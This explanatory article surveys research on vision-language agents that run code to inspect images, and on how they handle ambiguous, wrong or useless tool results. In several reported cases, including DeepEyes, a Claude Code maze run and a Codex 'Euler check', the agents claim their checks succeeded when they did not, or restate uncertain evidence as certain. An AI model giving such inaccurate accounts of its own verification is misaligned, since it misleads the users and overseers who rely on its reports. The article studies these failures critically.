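# How AI agents that run code handle ambiguous tool results, and whether repeated tool calls make them more reliable

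## What does it mean for an agent to check what it sees by running code?

Many large language models accept images as well as text, so a person can ask one about a photograph, a chart or a scanned form. Such a model can also work as an agent. Software called the harness runs the tools the model calls, keeps the transcript and limits how long the model can run. One common tool is the code interpreter, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) where the model runs code it has written and gets back text, numbers or images. If the model cannot make out a detail in a picture, it can use the code interpreter to crop and enlarge that part or to measure the pixels. This kind of reasoning is called "thinking with images".

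When an agent runs code to check what it sees, the result is often no clearer than its first look. How useful the check is then depends a good deal on how the agent handles the unclear result.

### The loop

Google calls the cycle "Think, Act, Observe", in which the model makes a plan, writes Python code and inspects the outcome (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*). The model receives an image and a question and writes a short program, which the harness runs in the sandbox. Whatever the program prints or draws goes into the transcript. The model then reads the updated transcript and either writes another program or answers. Each request to run code is a tool call, the output returned is a tool result, and the full record of the attempt is a trajectory.

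*PyVision* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such harness in detail, built around the models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The harness loads the image into the sandbox beforehand and tells the model the image's resolution, which helps it choose crop coordinates. Each program runs in its own process, so a crash does not end the session. Variables persist between calls, so the model can crop the image in the first call, filter the crop in the second and measure it in the third. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer.

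Most harnesses also set a call budget, a limit on the tool calls an agent may make on a task. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 209 tasks built on real photographs and screenshots, allows 30 turns. The sample code for Anthropic's models in *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025) stops after 20 rounds. If the model hasn't answered by then, the harness sends it a message that the zoom budget is gone and that it must answer from what it has seen.

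Cropping and enlarging part of an image can help a model see details it missed at first. Yasser and Abrams explain that Claude receives an image as patches of 28 by 28 pixels, at most 4,784 of them on the newer models, and that the system first shrinks larger images to fit. Cropping from the original file restores pixels lost in the shrinking. Enlarging the crop also spreads a small detail over more patches, which can help even when the system never shrank the image. Neither operation recovers detail that the camera didn't record.

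### Where the method came from

Programs that answer questions about images by calling smaller programs are older than today's agents. Neural Module Networks used a parser to arrange predefined functions into a procedure for each question, and successors such as VisProg and ViperGPT took the same broad approach. Zhao and colleagues class all of these as single-turn systems with a fixed set of tools. A system that runs only once has no chance to react to a poor result. Visual Sketchpad worked over several turns and could vary its procedure, but it still used tools that its designers had supplied.

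The approach reached a mass-market product in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that could crop, zoom and rotate a user's pictures while reasoning. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports a score of 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in high-resolution photographs. It also lists limitations: the models can make redundant tool calls, misread an image after a correct tool call, and reason differently across attempts, sometimes reaching a wrong answer. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT.

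OpenAI disclosed little about how the process worked internally. Later the same year, PyVision published a comparable loop that gave the model only Python and its libraries, so the model had to write its own tools. With this setup, GPT-4.1 gained 7.8 percentage points on V*, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 48.1% to 79.2% on a set of puzzles about simple shapes.

By late 2026, checking images by running code is an ordinary product feature. Google's *Code execution* page, written for Gemini 3.8 Flash, lists reading a distant gauge as a typical use, and Google's *Agentic vision* page for its robotics models adds measuring the fluid in a container and reading the markings on a circuit board. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, GPT-6 Astra can crop, zoom and rotate images or read individual pixels. Anthropic's guide includes a ready-made zoom tool, but says an agent that can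 run code will typically write its own.

### What can come back from a call

An ambiguous result is a tool result that leaves two or more answers plausible. The clearest example comes from work without images. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on text-based tasks such as making a booking. The first booking attempt returned an unclear status that fitted two hidden versions of the world, one where the booking had gone through and one where it had not.

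The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A user uploads a photograph of a parked car and asks for its registration number. Six of the seven characters on the number plate are legible, but the fourth is blurred. The agent crops and enlarges it and gets a rounded shape whose left edge might be open or closed, so the character could be a 3 or an 8. Whether the crop is ambiguous depends on the question, because the same crop is clear enough to show that the character is a digit.

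Some tool calls fail with an explicit error message, such as when the agent asks for a crop with impossible coordinates. Products handle these errors well. Google notes that Gemini may regenerate its code up to five times after an error, and OpenAI describes a model rewriting a failed program until it runs. A blurred crop doesn't trigger these retries. The program ran and returned an image, so the harness treats the call as successful.

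A silent failure is a call that appears to succeed but returns wrong, incomplete or irrelevant content. Su and colleagues publish a trajectory in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote code to extract each piece from a photo of a jigsaw. The code merged touching pieces and extracted 24 instead of 35. The puzzle was six by six with one piece missing, so in this case there was an expected count to check the result against.

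A useless result does nothing to answer the question. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of visual search whose test models include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, deliberately produces such results by replacing every crop the model requests with an all-black image of the same size. A clear but wrong result is more dangerous because it strongly supports a false answer. Suppose the car's fourth character is really a 3, and the agent applies a contrast filter that happens to fill in the gaps on its left side. The filter runs exactly as coded, but the output shows a crisp 8. These categories overlap somewhat (the crisp 8 is also the kind of silent failure that shows no sign of the error), but they call for different remedies.

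Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) make that last point for text tools in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, a study of Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks. An incomplete result often looks wrong by the tool's own format and often calls for a retry. An inconsistent result is well formed but conflicts with something outside it, such as an earlier result, so the agent needs to check it against an independent source. An ambiguous result is also well formed, but it contradicts nothing because it is compatible with more than one answer. To catch it, the agent has to notice that another answer fits as well as the one it first thought of.

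Few experiments give agents ambiguous tool results. Most substitute black, random, incomplete or false ones, so their findings only partly apply to ambiguous results. If an agent answers confidently from a black crop, it would probably accept a blurred one too, but an agent that rejects the black crop may still accept the blurred one.

### Four ways to respond

The agent with the half-legible plate can accept the result, read the shape as an 8, and give the user seven characters. This is settling if another call could have resolved the ambiguity. The doubt also tends to disappear at this point, because once the model has written "the fourth character is 8" in its transcript, every later step starts from an 8. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in web search, where an agent restates partial snippets as a clean finding and its later reasoning looks more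 certain than the evidence allows.

An agent can also accept an ambiguous result after many attempts to resolve it. In another AGENTVISTA case, Gemini 3 Pro had to identify an author from photographs in a bookshop window. It tried to extract the names as text but got noise. It then cropped the display, but the faces were still ambiguous at that resolution, and reverse image searches found nothing useful. The model went on as if it had the list of names, comparing the bestseller records of authors it had guessed at. After thirteen calls, it answered Anthony Doerr, but the correct answer was Donna Tartt.

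A second option is to retry with different parameters, such as a tighter crop, a different enlargement or more contrast. This is iterative refinement when the agent chooses each call based on earlier results. In a successful example from PyVision, the model adjusted its crop over three turns until it had isolated a small advertising board and could read the word "YOGA". For the number plate, if the agent cut the first enlargement from a shrunken copy, a new crop from the original file will have more pixels and may show the gaps of a 3. If the camera never recorded the gaps, no crop will show them. Raising the contrast may then produce a 3 at one setting and an 8 at another, and an agent that stops at the first sharp picture will treat an ambiguous result as clear and may well be wrong.

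Instead of looking again, the agent can also change method. It could write a script that draws a clean 3 and a clean 8 in the plate's typeface, blurs both as much as the neighbouring characters are blurred, and computes which is closer to the crop. This still relies on the same poor pixels, so the agent could instead look for the number in another source, such as a second photograph or a permit behind the windscreen.

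Finally, the agent can tell the user that the fourth character is either a 3 or an 8 and that the photograph is not clear enough to determine which. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, defines an honest report for two similar situations. When a necessary tool keeps failing, the agent passes if it says so or labels the unverifiable parts of its output. When tool outputs contradict one another, it must point out the discrepancy, and it fails if it silently picks one side. By that standard, an agent would pass if it reported six characters as certain and flagged the fourth as uncertain.

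Reporting that the result is unclear also has a drawback. If a crop from the original file would have shown a 3, the user gets less information than the photograph contained. The right response therefore depends on whether there is more information to get, and the agent has to judge this from the unclear result itself.

### Why the check is not independent

A second reading is most useful when its errors are independent of the first reading's. In this loop, the same model chooses the region, writes the code and interprets the result. A model already biased toward reading a digit as an 8 may crop and sharpen the image until the digit's loops look closed, then read it as an 8.

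Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, a study of six open models that zoom into images, write the structure down. Let *I* be the image, *Q* the question, *T* a tool call, *O* the result it returns and *Y* the answer. With *f* for the model and *E* for the program that does the cropping:

- *T* = *f*(*I*, *Q*, earlier calls and results)
- *O* = *E*(*I*, *T*)
- *Y* = *f*(*I*, *Q*, all calls and results)

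The model appears in the first and third lines. Only *E* lies outside it, and *E* crops the region the model specifies. The third line also shows how the model can answer without using the evidence. *I* and *Q* feed into *Y* directly, so the model can answer from its first impression whatever the crop contains. The calls also feed into *Y*, so the act of zooming may itself raise the model's confidence in an earlier guess. Wang and colleagues call this an action-induced shortcut.

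Suppose the first enlargement leaves the odds at 3 to 2 that the digit is an 8 rather than a 3, a probability of 60%. The agent looks again and reads another 8. This second reading multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability if the digit is an 8 to its probability if the digit is a 3, given the first reading in both cases. If the second reading was four times as likely with a true 8, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%. But if the model reads the same smudge the same way whichever digit it is, the ratio is one and the probability stays at 60%. The transcript shows the same two matching readings in both cases.

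Something similar happened when Gemini 3 Pro tried to identify a university basketball arena for AGENTVISTA. It misread an unclear logo on the floor, settled on the wrong university, and then treated features that many arenas share, such as roof trusses, as supporting evidence.

A computation over pixels, unlike the model's own vision, is not biased towards the expected answer. PyVision opens with a picture that resembles a famous illusion in which two equal circles look unequal, but the circles in this picture really do differ in size. A model without tools gave the remembered answer, "same size". With Python, it isolated the circles, computed their sizes and answered correctly. However, only the measurement is independent of the model's expectations. In a puzzle about nested squares, PyVision's model detected ten outlines, inferred five squares, and confirmed the count by printing the perimeters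 of the outlines. The count was correct, but the perimeters came from the same ten outlines, so the confirmation would also have missed any square that the detector had missed. Doshi makes a stronger claim for a similar technique, in which Gemini draws a numbered box over each finger of a hand before counting, so that the answer rests on "pixel-perfect understanding". But the model decides where the boxes go, so a finger it overlooks gets no box.

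However good the code is, the model still has to read the output correctly. Yasser and Abrams drew a chart in which two lines run about eight pixels apart near a crossing, and asked which line was higher at a given month. Claude Fable 5 was right in 4 of 40 attempts without the zoom tool and in all 40 with it, though Yasser and Abrams had tuned the example to suit that model. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same chart and tool, was right one time in ten.

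## How far can image-processing code make up for weak perception?

Enlarging a crop helps a model read small details, but some content is readable only when the image is shrunk. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 112 generated pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a city street, with a word or an object worked into the large-scale pattern of the scene. People find the hidden content by squinting or stepping back. When asked only what the picture contained, the models found it in 0 to 5.36% of cases. Naming the hidden word or object in the question raised the best score only to 10.71%, and telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast made almost no difference. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels themselves, accuracy rose to between 91% and 100%.

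So a line of code can supply something the model's vision lacks, but it is hard to choose the right line and to tell whether it worked.

### How the result depends on the settings

Shrinking an image helps only within a range of sizes. Li and colleagues showed five models one picture, with "New York" hidden in it, at different scales. All five read the words at 32 to 128 pixels, three could still read them below 32, and none could above 128. Changing the picture's brightness and contrast almost always failed.

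*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports accuracy at each scale, which a single picture can't provide. Its test images, each 1,000 pixels square, contain digits, letters and Chinese characters of three sizes hidden in either a realistic scene or a noise texture. Ten people read about 99% of the characters. GPT-5.2 read 9.3% of those in noise and 3.3% of those in scenes, but 89.1% of the same characters on plain white.

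Tu and colleagues trace the failure to the fine texture of the background, which draws a model's attention away from the coarser shapes of the characters. In a widely used image encoder, nearly all of the strongest attention fell on the characters when they were on a white background, but less than 60% did when they were hidden. Filtering out the fine texture raised that share to 73.7%, and also shrinking the image raised it to 88.3%.

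The method removes the texture with a low-pass filter, which keeps the gradual changes in brightness across an image and discards the rapid ones. It then shrinks the result and pastes it onto a white canvas, repeating the process at three strengths. The strongest keeps the lowest 1.2% of the frequency range and shrinks the image to a tenth of its width, and the weakest keeps 5% and shrinks it to two-fifths. The middle settings are the geometric means of those two, so each view is twice as wide as the one before, from strongest to weakest. The model gets all three views and the original in one prompt.

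The researchers also gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, just one of the processed views beside the original. Which view worked best depended on the size of the hidden characters:

| Processed views supplied | Large characters | Medium characters | Small characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest filter only | 76.1% | 65.4% | 47.0% |
| Middle filter only | 54.3% | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| Weakest filter only | 15.1% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
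| All three | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

An agent looking for hidden text doesn't know its size in advance, so it can't tell which filter it needs. If the filter is too weak, the background still dominates and the output looks like an ordinary street. The picture may then contain no text, or it may contain text at a scale the filter did not bring out. If the filter is too strong for a small digit, the gaps in the digit close up, and a 6, an 8 and a 0 may all leave much the same blob. A threshold turns every pixel darker than a chosen value black and the rest white. It can fill the gap in a 3 and produce an 8 if the value is too high, or break the outline of an 8 and produce a 3 if the value is too low.

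A bad setting can also ruin a result that was clear. For comparison, Tu and colleagues tested an existing remedy that blurs the image and then evens out its brightness levels. For GPT-5.2, this raised accuracy on large characters hidden in noise from 3.1% to 33.4%, but cut accuracy on small characters on plain white from 98.6% to 0.7%.

Supplying several views at once means the model doesn't have to choose a setting, and the gains are large. GPT-5.2's score rose to 62.9% on noise backgrounds and 50.2% on scenes, still far below the human score. The extra computation is modest. For Qwen3-VL-8B, three extra views increased the input from 1,023 to 2,949 tokens and the running time from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds. Beyond three views, the gains were marginal. The model also needs to see the original image. On SimpleVQA, a test of ordinary factual questions about images, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 5.0%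 when the model saw only the processed views, but was 46.5% when the original was included. Every picture in the hidden-character test contained characters, so the scores don't measure how often a filter would lead a model to report text that isn't there.

An agent that works through a series of tool calls has to choose the operations itself. In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose from a fixed set: crop, resize, rotate, flip, remove noise and detect edges. They first tried brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpening and thresholding too, but dropped all five because they had a negligible effect on what the model could read. This agrees with *SemVink*, where brightness and contrast edits also failed. It also suggests that some of the most obvious edits for an agent to try on an unclear image are among the least useful, at least for models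 of that period.

Their test, AdvOCR, has 100 questions about text that people have disguised or distorted in images, often to get past automatic moderation. The trained model answered 55% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 24% for the next best model, Qwen3-VL-plus, and 17% for GPT-5. Without its tools, the trained model scored 22%, so most of its lead came from the image operations. Models without this training also improved when the researchers made them request one round of edits before answering. GPT-5-mini rose from 13% to 23%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 15% to 25%. The comparison somewhat favors the trained model, because its training data included similar disguised images and the researchers had picked test images that GPT-5 misread.

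Xu and colleagues ran their model on the hidden pictures from *SemVink*, where it scored 61.2%. When Li and colleagues chose how far to shrink the pictures themselves, even small open models scored above 90%. The models differ, but the gap suggests that choosing the operation is a large part of the difficulty. Xu and colleagues' model called its resize tool on only about 68% of the pictures, although resizing is the one operation known to work. Thyme-7B, which was trained to write its own image-processing code and could in principle have shrunk the pictures too, scored 2.2%.

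### Coding agents on photograph-like images

Hidden text is a special case because one well-chosen filter nearly solves it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) presents ActiveVision, a benchmark of tasks that require looking at an image many times. It has 17 tasks with five items each. In some tasks, the model counts scattered things, such as the separate regions in an aerial view. In others, it follows a path, such as a rope through a tangle of crossings. In the rest, it compares fine details, for example by counting the patches of cloth that exactly match a template.

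A program first draws each image, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then repaints the drawing as a realistic scene, turning lines into ropes on driftwood or a maze into a garden of hedges. Repainting could change the correct answer, but three people working without tools averaged 96.1%, so most of the original answers were still correct afterward.

The models did very badly without tools. The best, GPT-5.5, got 9 of 85 items right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Raising its reasoning setting from lowest to highest improved accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. The same model scored 2.4% when given the question without the image.

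Zhang and colleagues then ran three coding agents, each in a fresh sandbox that contained only the image and the question. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent and Claude Code is Anthropic's. Both could write any code and view the images it produced.

| | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Tool calls per item | Minutes per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 10.6% | 37.6% | 34 | 12.5 | $2.74 |
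| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 2.4% | 24.7% | 53 | 14.7 | $4.23 |
| Claude Code (Fable 5) | 3.5% | 50.6% | 39 | 13.9 | $7.63 |
| People | 96.1% | – | – | 0.6 | – |

About half of the agents' calls ran code and the other half opened an image. The number of calls does not predict success, since the Opus 4.8 agent made the most calls and got the fewest items right. How well a model sees images without tools doesn't predict its score with them either. Fable 5 scored below GPT-5.5 without tools and well above it with them.

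Most of the gains came from the comparison tasks, where the three agents scored between 43% and 66%. These tasks are easy to turn into arithmetic. To count exact copies of a shape, for example, a program can cut out the template, lay it over each candidate and measure the mismatch, which leaves the model little to judge by eye. Following a path was much harder. Of 25 such items, Codex solved one, the Opus 4.8 agent three and the Fable 5 agent ten. No agent solved any of the items that asked for the number of closed loops in a tangle.

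### Two ways the code went wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe two recurring silent failures. In one, standard image-processing code breaks down on realistic textures. In the other, the agent does not notice an error that is visible in a picture it produced.

Textured backgrounds can cause trouble, as they did in one face-counting item. The image showed a network of beads joined by strands, lying on cobblestones, and the question was how many areas the strands enclosed. For a connected network drawn without crossings, Euler's formula gives the number of enclosed areas as *E* − *V* + 1, where *E* is the number of strands and *V* the number of beads. Codex wrote code to pick out the network by colour and remarked that the cracks between the stones were "noisy but separable". The code found 67 strands and 56 beads, so Codex answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The network had 77 strands and 68 beads,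 so the correct answer was 10.

The code had missed 12 beads and 10 strands. In the formula, each missed bead raises the answer by one and each missed strand lowers it by one, so the errors mostly cancelled and the answer was only two too high. Codex called this calculation its "Euler check", but the formula gives a whole number for any pair of counts, and both counts came from the same faulty mask. A real check would have compared the detected beads with the photograph.

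The maze item is an example of the missed error. The task was to find which two openings in the outer hedge a path connected. Claude Code made a mask, a black-and-white version of the image with walls in white and corridors in black. It then ran a flood fill, which starts at one opening and spreads to every corridor pixel it can reach. The mask marked a shadowed stretch of hedge as corridor. This gap joined two separate corridors, so the fill ran from opening F to opening D. Claude Code drew the route in red over the maze, looked at the picture and wrote that the route was "never crossing hedge walls". The route did cross a hedge wall, so the answer, D–F, was wrong.

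The shadowed hedge was the unclear part of the photograph. The threshold turned every pixel black or white, so the mask no longer showed which pixels had been unclear, and everything computed from it looked equally certain. Code can therefore turn an ambiguous image into a clear but wrong result.

The remaining two cases are similar. In a task that compares outlines, an agent's code included shadows and paper creases in the shapes it extracted, and one pair of different outlines came out as the same. In a task that asks which coloured zones a curve visits, Codex's tracing program jumped to another strand at a crossing and then stopped early, and Codex submitted the shortened route.

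### Can an agent with weak perception catch its own mistakes?

From these cases Zhang and colleagues conclude that "a model that cannot see cannot tell when its code is wrong". Four chosen cases show that this happens, but not how often. The paper's tests without tools offer some indirect support for the conclusion. In two tasks, models had to identify which parts of a pair of panels differed. They missed between 73% and 100% of the real differences, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, but wrongly reported a difference in at most 21% of identical parts. When in doubt, they answered "same". Checking an overlay is a similar kind of comparison, because the agent has to spot where the drawn route departs from the corridor, so a model with this habit will tend to approve its own work.

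The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. Fable 5 solved 3.5% of the items without code and 50.6% with it. It could hardly have done that unless it caught some of the mistakes in its programs or nearly always wrote them correctly the first time, which seems unlikely at 39 calls per item. Checking is often easier than solving. A model that can't follow a corridor through a whole maze may still be able to judge whether a red line crosses a hedge in one enlarged crop. Zhang and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe the agents as reducing verification to simpler visual checks.

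An agent can also detect some errors without seeing well, by checking whether a result changes with the settings. In the maze, the agent could have repeated the flood fill at several thresholds. If D and F were joined at some thresholds and separated at others, the link needed a closer look. In the network, it could have checked whether the bead count stayed the same as the colour range changed. These tests compare numbers, which language models handle much better than hedged wording. They miss errors that occur at every setting, such as a bead hidden under a leaf.

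### Putting the output into words

Part of the problem is the form in which results come back, because an agent that draws an overlay has to read it with the same weak vision that made the overlay necessary. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, 2026) kept the tools the same and changed only the form of their output. It used six tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual questions, with tools that estimate depth, motion or matching points. The model received the tool's output either as an image or as a short structured text called a perception program.

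The text version of a depth map describes the image as a grid. It lists each cell's position and its nearest and farthest depths, and adds a line such as "in front of" for neighbouring cells whose average depths differ by more than a set margin. On questions that require relating two views of a scene, GPT-5 Mini scored 41.35% with no tool, 45.11% with the motion map as an image and 86.47% with the text. The image sometimes lowered scores. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.12% with no tool, 33.83% with the image and 63.91% with the text.

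Janjua and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 Mini could read depth maps by giving it a map and worked examples and asking it to fill in the depth of each grid cell. On a three-by-three grid, it got the near-to-far order roughly right, but agreement with the true order fell towards zero as the grid became finer. When the researchers gave the model its own transcriptions, its accuracy on the depth questions stayed near 50% at every grid size. Accurate transcriptions helped more as the grid became finer, so the image contained useful information that the model could not extract.

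This weakens the claim about code and sight, because a model that misreads a picture of a result may still reason well about the same result in words or numbers. But the result itself can still be wrong. Codex had its network in numerical form, 56 and 67, and those numbers were wrong. Janjua and colleagues acknowledge that tool errors carry into the text.

The conversion can also hide uncertainty. The motion text labels a cell "left" if its average horizontal movement is below zero and "right" otherwise, so a cell that barely moves, or doesn't move at all, still gets a direction. The depth text does better, because the model can tell from a wide range that a cell contains several surfaces. An agent that writes its own code could go further and print each measurement with its margin. For the blurred character on the number plate, it could print the match scores for both 3 and 8, since "8"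 alone would hide how close they were. These results carry over only partly to agents in general, because the researchers picked a suitable tool for each task and wrote the conversion by hand, whereas an agent facing an unfamiliar image has to work that out alone.

### Borrowing another model's eyes

Another remedy is to have a second model inspect the images. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "Vision-as-a-Tool" and tested it on coding agents that had to reproduce a picture as a web page, a vector drawing or a 3D object, with 100 cases of each. The agent rendered its code, compared the result with the target and revised the code. Besides using its own vision, it could call five tools run by Gemini 3.8 Flash. These described a layout, located an element, reported the details of a region, gave a yes or no on whether a region matched a description, and listed the differences between two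 images.

All four agents with vision, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, improved on every measure in all three tasks. On web pages, Opus 4.8's score for how well the edges in its copy matched those in the original rose from 0.326 to 0.432, where 1 is a perfect match. GLM-5.2, which accepts only text, scored 0.591 on a random half of the cases, while GPT-5.5, using only its own vision, scored 0.539 on the full set. Taken at face value, these results show that a model without vision can detect that its code is wrong if something else inspects the output and describes it in words.

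The form of the questions also mattered. Yang and colleagues replaced the five fixed tools with one that let GPT-5.6 Sol ask Gemini 3.8 Flash any question. On the 3D task, the geometric error was 0.0157 with no outside help, 0.0070 with free questions and 0.0035 with the five fixed tools. The agent used its free questions for much the same purposes as the fixed tools, comparing views and inspecting parts, but less consistently.

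These copying tasks are easier to check than most because the target picture is always available, and any difference between it and the copy is an error. An agent reading a number plate has no correct version to compare its crop with, and a second model might misread a blurred character in the same way as the first.

### How much newer models still miss

Perception remains the weak point of the strongest models, though how weak depends on the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple text and image questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted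 for 73% of the wrong answers.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive judgements about pictures, attributes a lower share of errors to perception. Of 8,573 failures from 24 models, it attributes 53% to perception, 41% to failing to infer something the picture implies and 5% to abstract reasoning. The two perception figures come from different mixes of questions, so neither is a general rate. Both are also shares of errors, so perception can account for most mistakes even in a model that makes few.

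Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text, and Zhang and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5.5. Longer reasoning uses what the model has already taken from the image, while a crop or a measurement can add new information, which is why code raised scores on ActiveVision when longer reasoning barely did.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) is at the harder end of the range, with 2,876 questions that three ordinary people each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model tested on ActiveVision, did best, with at least one right answer in three attempts on 65.6% of the questions. On counting it scored 27.5%, again the highest of the eight models, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark leaves out questions that models had already mastered, so these scores exaggerate how often a model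 would fail in ordinary use. None of the three benchmarks tests coding agents, so they don't show how much of the remaining gap GPT-6 Astra could close by writing code.

In one experiment that bears on this, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the vector-drawing task and let it act as its own outside checker, so the same model wrote the code and answered the five kinds of question about the rendered image. It improved on every measure, with its edge score rising from 0.831 to 0.855. The checker's perception was no better than the coder's, so the gain must have come from asking specific questions or from doing more work. Extra work is a plausible explanation because neither version had a fixed budget, and each stopped when the drawing seemed complete. In the 3D task, GPT-5.6 Sol with the outside checks was still improving its objects after the version without them had stopped.

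## In image tasks, do agents accept the first result or try again?

An agent that crops a photo to read a number plate sometimes gets a piece of pavement because it gave the wrong coordinates. It can detect the mistake and try again, or answer as if the crop had shown the plate. Researchers test which it does by deliberately swapping the crops. When Wang and colleagues did this to the six open models in their study, three answered about as accurately as before on the main test. The other three often kept requesting new crops until they ran out of calls, and their accuracy fell sharply.

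A piece of pavement is wrong rather than ambiguous, so these tests mostly measure whether an agent takes any notice of what comes back.

### When every crop is wrong

Wang and colleagues first measured how much the tools helped by having each model answer the same questions with its tools and again with a prompt that offered none. On the 191 multiple-choice questions of V*, tools raised scores by 0 to 6.9 percentage points. They helped more on VisualProbe, a harder search test, where Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3.7 points lower with tools than without.

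The researchers then gave the tools back and replaced every crop with a random piece of the same photograph, cut to the same shape. Nothing warned the models, and each could make up to 12 calls. A model that used up its calls without answering got the question wrong. On V*, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with real crops | Accuracy with random crops | Calls per question (real → random) | Reached the call limit with random crops |
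|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50.3% |

DeepEyes called the crop tool about once per question, whether the tool returned real or random crops, and almost never called it a second time. Pixel Reasoner did much the same, but random crops lowered its score on MME-RealWorld-Lite by 15.1 points, so its answers do depend partly on the crops. Thyme, the only one of the six that writes its own code, made about one call for every ten questions, so replacing real crops with random ones had little effect on it.

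Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models often wrote in their reasoning that a crop did not match the request. When asked what a glove was made of, Mini-o3 received a crop with no glove in it, concluded that it had selected the wrong region, and chose another. That explanation makes sense, because models often do select the wrong region. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) cites earlier work in which only 57% of crops contained the target object. In this experiment, selecting a better region could not help because the next crop was random too.

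The loss of more than 60 points is therefore poor evidence against trying again in general, because in ordinary use the next crop would at least come from the region the model asked for. The experiment does show that these models were bad at stopping. After three or four crops unrelated to the request, a broken tool is a more likely explanation than a badly chosen region, and the models could still have answered from the original photograph.

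Part of the loss came from running out of calls. In a control run, the harness sent a message to any model that reached the limit, instructing it to answer immediately without further calls. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered from 30.4% to 73.0% and Qwen3-VL-4B from 38.2% to 69.6%, but Mini-o3 reached only 36.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to lost visual evidence, but acknowledge that other reactions may have contributed.

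Lost evidence can't explain most of the drop, though. Without any tools, Mini-o3 scored 82.3% on these questions and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2%. Losing every useful crop should only erase the gains from cropping, which were about 5.5 and 6.9 points respectively. But after a run of random crops, Mini-o3 scored about 46 points lower than it had without tools, and Qwen3-VL-8B about 11 points lower. The bad results evidently made the models worse at using a photograph they still had. The experiment doesn't show whether the crops misled them or merely cluttered the transcript.

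The type of bad crop mattered too. When the crops were plain black, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, twice its score with random crops, and reached the call limit on only 26.2% of questions. In the glove example, it apologized for a technical problem with the image, went back to the original photograph and answered "rubber". Wang and colleagues conclude that these models recognize an obvious fault but are misled by a plausible crop. That fits the results for black and random crops, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 28.8% with crops of coloured noise, which look nothing like a photograph. Perhaps the model treats a black image as a sign of a broken tool and anything else as a reason to look again. Mini-o3 did worst with black crops, at 13.6%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

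DeepEyes, by contrast, settled for its first result on the same glove question. Before calling the tool, it had already reasoned that the glove was probably rubber, and it said it would zoom in to confirm. The tool returned noise, but DeepEyes wrote that the glove was indeed smooth and pliable, as if the check had succeeded, and answered "rubber".

When a crop misses its target, switching tools can be better than ignoring the problem or asking for more crops until the calls run out. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to choose among visual tools, includes a trajectory in which the model guessed the coordinates of some text on a screen three times and missed. No error message appeared, but the model saw that the crops were in the wrong place and worked out that its own position estimates were the problem. It then switched to an object detector, which found the region in one step when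 asked for "text on the screen".

### How much a single crop changes the answer

Replacing every crop also changes the thoughts the model writes and the calls it makes afterward. To isolate the effect of one crop, Wang and colleagues froze the transcript just after a call and made two versions, one with the real crop and one with a random crop. They ended each version with the marker that opens an answer, then read the probability the model gave each option.

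From these probabilities they computed a gap, *g*, which is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. A model certain of the right answer has a gap of 1, and a model certain of a wrong one has a gap of −1. With *g*(before) for the gap just before the call, the Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) of a crop is:

VEG = [*g*(real crop) − *g*(before)] − [*g*(random crop) − *g*(before)]

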